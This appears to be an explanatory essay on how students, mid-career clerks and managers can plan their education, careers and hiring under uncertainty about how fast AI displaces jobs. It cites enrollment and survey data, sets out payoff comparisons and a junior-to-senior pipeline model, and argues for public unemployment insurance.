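A government preparing for AI can spread its risk over millions of people. If it budgets for one clerk in ten to lose their job, it only has to be right about the total. An individual clerk can't spread the risk this way, because they either keep their job or lose it. They also have only one career, limited savings and almost no influence over how fast AI develops.

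Individuals can decide faster than governments. A clerk who wants to retrain doesn't have to wait for a legislature or a contractor, so a two-year course can begin within months. Someone who needs two years to prepare can watch the evidence for longer before acting than a state that needs six. The clerk may also see some of that evidence sooner. If an insurer stops hiring trainees, or lets AI settle claims without a clerk's check, its staff will know long before the change appears in national statistics.

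### A student choosing a degree

Students can't adjust as quickly, because a bachelor's degree usually takes four years. Brian Rosenberg, a former college president, says in MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) that what freshmen expect to lead to a job often no longer does by the time they graduate. In fall 2023, the University of Michigan had 2,503 computer science majors, more than three times the number ten years earlier, but its computer science enrollment is now down 48 percent. One student who began a computer science degree in Utah in 2023 graduated this year with $96,000 of debt and works as a fast-food cashier while she looks for a job as a web developer.

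Students are changing what they study. *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (National Student Clearinghouse, 2026) reports that computer science enrollment at four-year colleges fell by 8.1 percent in 2025. Preliminary figures in the Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) show a further 12.4 percent drop this fall, while enrollment in health programs rose by 6.2 percent. Total enrollment barely changed, so students seem mostly to be choosing other subjects rather than skipping college. In an October 2025 survey by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, 16 percent of students said they had already changed their field of study because of AI.

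Students who are leaving a subject may be overreacting. If many leave at once, employers could be short of graduates four years later. The head of a Utah college thinks this could happen in computer science, though he has an interest in saying so.

A student who skips a degree, takes a short course in hands-on work and starts earning might do best if change is fast, but may give up decades of higher pay if it is slow. Borrowing heavily for a degree that leads to one kind of office job is risky if change is fast. An inexpensive degree that combines a technical subject with a field such as health would be acceptable in both cases, especially if the student can choose a specialty late and do paid work along the way.

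Work experience matters more than it used to. Fortune (2026) reports an analysis by the consulting firm PwC, which found that 52 percent of the new skills employers ask for in entry-level job ads in the occupations most exposed to AI were skills usually associated with experienced workers, compared with 7 percent in the least exposed. Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Wiping Out Entry-level Jobs* (2026) advises first-time job seekers to look for companies that are going against the hiring trend.

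### A clerk in mid-career

Many workers are worried, but the evidence that they are preparing is mixed. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average American worker sees a 20 percent chance of losing their job to AI within two years. They found no statistically significant effect of AI on job ads or layoffs in exposed occupations. Workers who use AI for more hours a week are more afraid than similar people in the same broad occupation who use it less. These heavier users may be seeing early what AI can do, or they may be underestimating how long employers take to act on it.

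The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (2026) found that workers worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their income in the coming year, after adjusting for income and other differences. We would normally expect people who think they will lose their job to save more, but some of these workers may already have been short of money. The survey measured what people expected to save, which may differ from what they actually saved.

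Training is also uneven. In a survey by the testing organization ETS, 71 percent of American workers said they were developing new skills (Prenori, *Most US Workers Fear Obsolescence In AI Era*, 2026). But PwC's *Companies risk losing their most AI-savvy employees while leaving majority behind* (2026) reports that workers' access to training is falling as AI use grows.

Learning to use AI is the most common advice and is easy to follow, but it is less clear that it protects anyone's job. In a Gallup survey, 62 percent of laid-off workers had not used AI, though only 1 percent named AI or automation as the main reason for their layoff (Revell, 2026, *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*). People who use AI tend to have more education and higher pay, which could explain why they were less likely to be laid off.

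Older research on layoffs is a better guide. The economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found that American men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs eventually gave up 1.4 years of earnings if the layoff came when national unemployment was below 6 percent, but 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. This suggests that a clerk who expects to have to change jobs should try to do so before many others are looking for work.

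Research on German workers by Christina Gathmann and Uta Schönberg suggests that skills carry over best between occupations with similar tasks. But the jobs most like a claims clerk's are also exposed to AI, so a clerk might do better in a job that uses the same knowledge of insurance for different tasks, such as inspecting damaged houses. Employment of project managers and information-security experts has grown by about 30 percent since late 2022, according to the January articles in The Economist that Wladawsky-Berger summarizes, but this doesn't show that displaced clerks can get those jobs.

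### Comparing three plans

Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 a year and is planning for the next ten years. If change is fast, the job disappears after two years. If it is slow, the job lasts all ten. All the numbers here are invented. The clerk can:

- **Leave now** for a two-year full-time course that costs $20,000, then earn $55,000 a year in a new occupation.
- **Stay** and make no preparations. If the job disappears, the clerk spends a year out of work and then earns $30,000 a year.
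- **Stay and study** in the evenings for two years, also for $20,000. If the job disappears, the clerk spends a year out of work and then earns $40,000 a year.

| Ten-year earnings minus course fees | Fast change | Slow change |
|---|---|---|
| Leave now | **$420,000** | $420,000 |
| Stay | $310,000 | **$500,000** |
| Stay and study | $360,000 | $480,000 |

Evening study can have the highest average even though it is never the best plan once the clerk knows how fast change was. If *p* is the probability of fast change, the averages in thousands of dollars are 420 for leaving, 500 − 190*p* for staying and 480 − 120*p* for evening study. Evening study has the highest average when *p* is between about 29 and 50 percent, and it never has the lowest.

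Averages are less useful to a clerk than to a government, because the clerk gets only one of these outcomes. Someone without two years of living expenses can't choose the full-time course, however good its average outcome. The example also assumes that AI won't disrupt the new occupation for ten years. If it does, leaving now looks much worse.

### A manager deciding whether to hire juniors

A manager at an insurance company could stop hiring trainees and have experienced staff do the work with AI. This works if AI soon replaces experienced staff too, but otherwise the company may run short of them. Hiring as many trainees as before for the same routine work makes sense only if change is slow. Steadily hiring a smaller number, and having them spend more time on customers and difficult claims, should work acceptably whether change is fast or slow.

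The Economist's January column *The diamond-shaped firm* gives three reasons not to slash entry-level jobs. Nobody knows how AI will affect work in the long run. Trained employees may leave, but having no future talent can be a bigger risk. And cutting junior jobs is a poor way to build a workforce that is good with AI, since young people have fewer fixed habits and use AI more. According to OpenAI, people aged 18 to 29 are more than twice as likely as people over 50 to use ChatGPT for work.

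The second reason depends on how AI changes the work, as Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, show with a theoretical model. Juniors do simpler work while they learn, and some become seniors each year. For the number of seniors to stay constant, newly qualified juniors have to replace the seniors who leave:

**juniors per senior = share of seniors leaving ÷ (share of juniors staying × share of juniors qualifying)**

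Suppose that each year 10 percent of seniors leave, 80 percent of juniors stay, and 10 percent of the juniors who stay learn enough to become seniors. To replace the seniors who leave, the industry needs 0.10 ÷ (0.80 × 0.10) = 1.25 juniors per senior. If it has 40 seniors who each complete two tasks and 50 juniors who each complete one, it completes 130 tasks.

If AI lets each senior complete three tasks, the 40 seniors complete 120 of the 130 tasks, and junior jobs fall from 50 to 10. Too few juniors then qualify to replace the seniors who leave, so employers have to hire juniors again. Eventually there are about 31 seniors and 38 juniors, the same ratio as before. Friebel and colleagues call the people who enter during the hiring freeze a "lost cohort". If AI instead doubles the share of juniors who qualify each year, the industry permanently needs only half as many juniors per senior.

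The model assumes a fixed amount of work and has not been tested against what firms actually did, but it shows why a manager shouldn't treat a temporary drop in the need for juniors as permanent.

Even a manager who accepts this may hope that competitors will do the training. Two Microsoft engineering leaders quoted by McKinsey want companies to keep hiring early-career developers even though these hires reduce capacity at first. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, proposes that firms that automate entry-level jobs pay into a shared fund for training beginners. Britain already requires larger employers to pay a levy that they can recover only by spending it on approved training.

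### Whether to plan mainly for early dates

People who work on AI's risks face a similar choice between projects that pay off quickly and ones that take years. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that they may be neglecting the slower ones. He once worried that advanced AI would arrive too soon for him to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book about threats to humanity's future. But there was time, and readers tell him the book led them to work on those threats. Because a person's best option is often several times better than their next best, Ord guesses that one that takes five to ten years to pay off will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI's arrival.

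One commenter on Ord's essay accepts many of his points but concludes that most people in the field should focus on short timelines. Work aimed at the next few years is easier to plan because less will have changed, and it may matter more because an early arrival is more dangerous. It also usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work designed for a distant date is less useful if AI comes early. The commenter sees a 50 percent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, so part of the disagreement with Ord is probably about the odds.

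The point about danger doesn't apply as well to a clerk, who is not trying to prevent a catastrophe. If change is very fast, a new skill may also lose its value before it has paid for itself. But it still makes sense to favor preparations that are useful whether change is fast or slow. Savings meant for an early layoff are still useful if the layoff never comes, whereas ten years of working toward a senior claims job may be wasted if AI takes over claims in two.

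A campaigner for pausing AI development argues that dates matter less than people think. The campaigner says that a plan that changes with every new forecast is too fragile, and that people give up good projects because they wouldn't finish before the median date. Giving up a degree for that reason can be a mistake. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that AI makes a four-year degree started today worthless five years from now, and a 40 percent chance that this takes 20 years. The median is five years, which leaves one year of benefit after graduation, but the average benefit is (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 16) = 7 years.

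Others in that debate replied that better forecasts help people choose what to do and persuade governments to pay attention. In the clerk's example, a new forecast that raises the estimated chance of fast change from 40 to 60 percent would make leaving now the better plan, but a rise from 35 to 45 percent would not.

Forecasts may have little effect on most people. In March 2024, researchers told different groups of Americans that AI capable of replacing many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The date made little difference to how worried they were, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*.

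### Why individuals still need public insurance

A clerk who saves 10 percent of their pay for two years will have 2.4 months' pay. Senator Wyden's bill would provide 26 weeks of benefits at 75 percent of pay, worth about 4.5 months' pay, unless the state maximum reduced it. The clerk would need almost four years to save that much, and many people can't save 10 percent.

Individual plans also work less well when many people need them at once. One clerk can retrain as a damage inspector, but if thousands do, there won't be enough jobs. Davis and von Wachter found that layoffs cost workers twice as much when unemployment is high, which suggests how serious this could be.

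The clerk also can't easily buy private insurance against losing the job. The economist Nathaniel Hendren found that workers know too much about their own risk for insurers to sell such policies at a profit. People who expect a layoff are the most eager to buy, which pushes up the price until everyone else drops out. So the early warning that helps a clerk prepare also makes the clerk hard to insure. A public system avoids this problem by covering workers whether or not they expect to lose their jobs.
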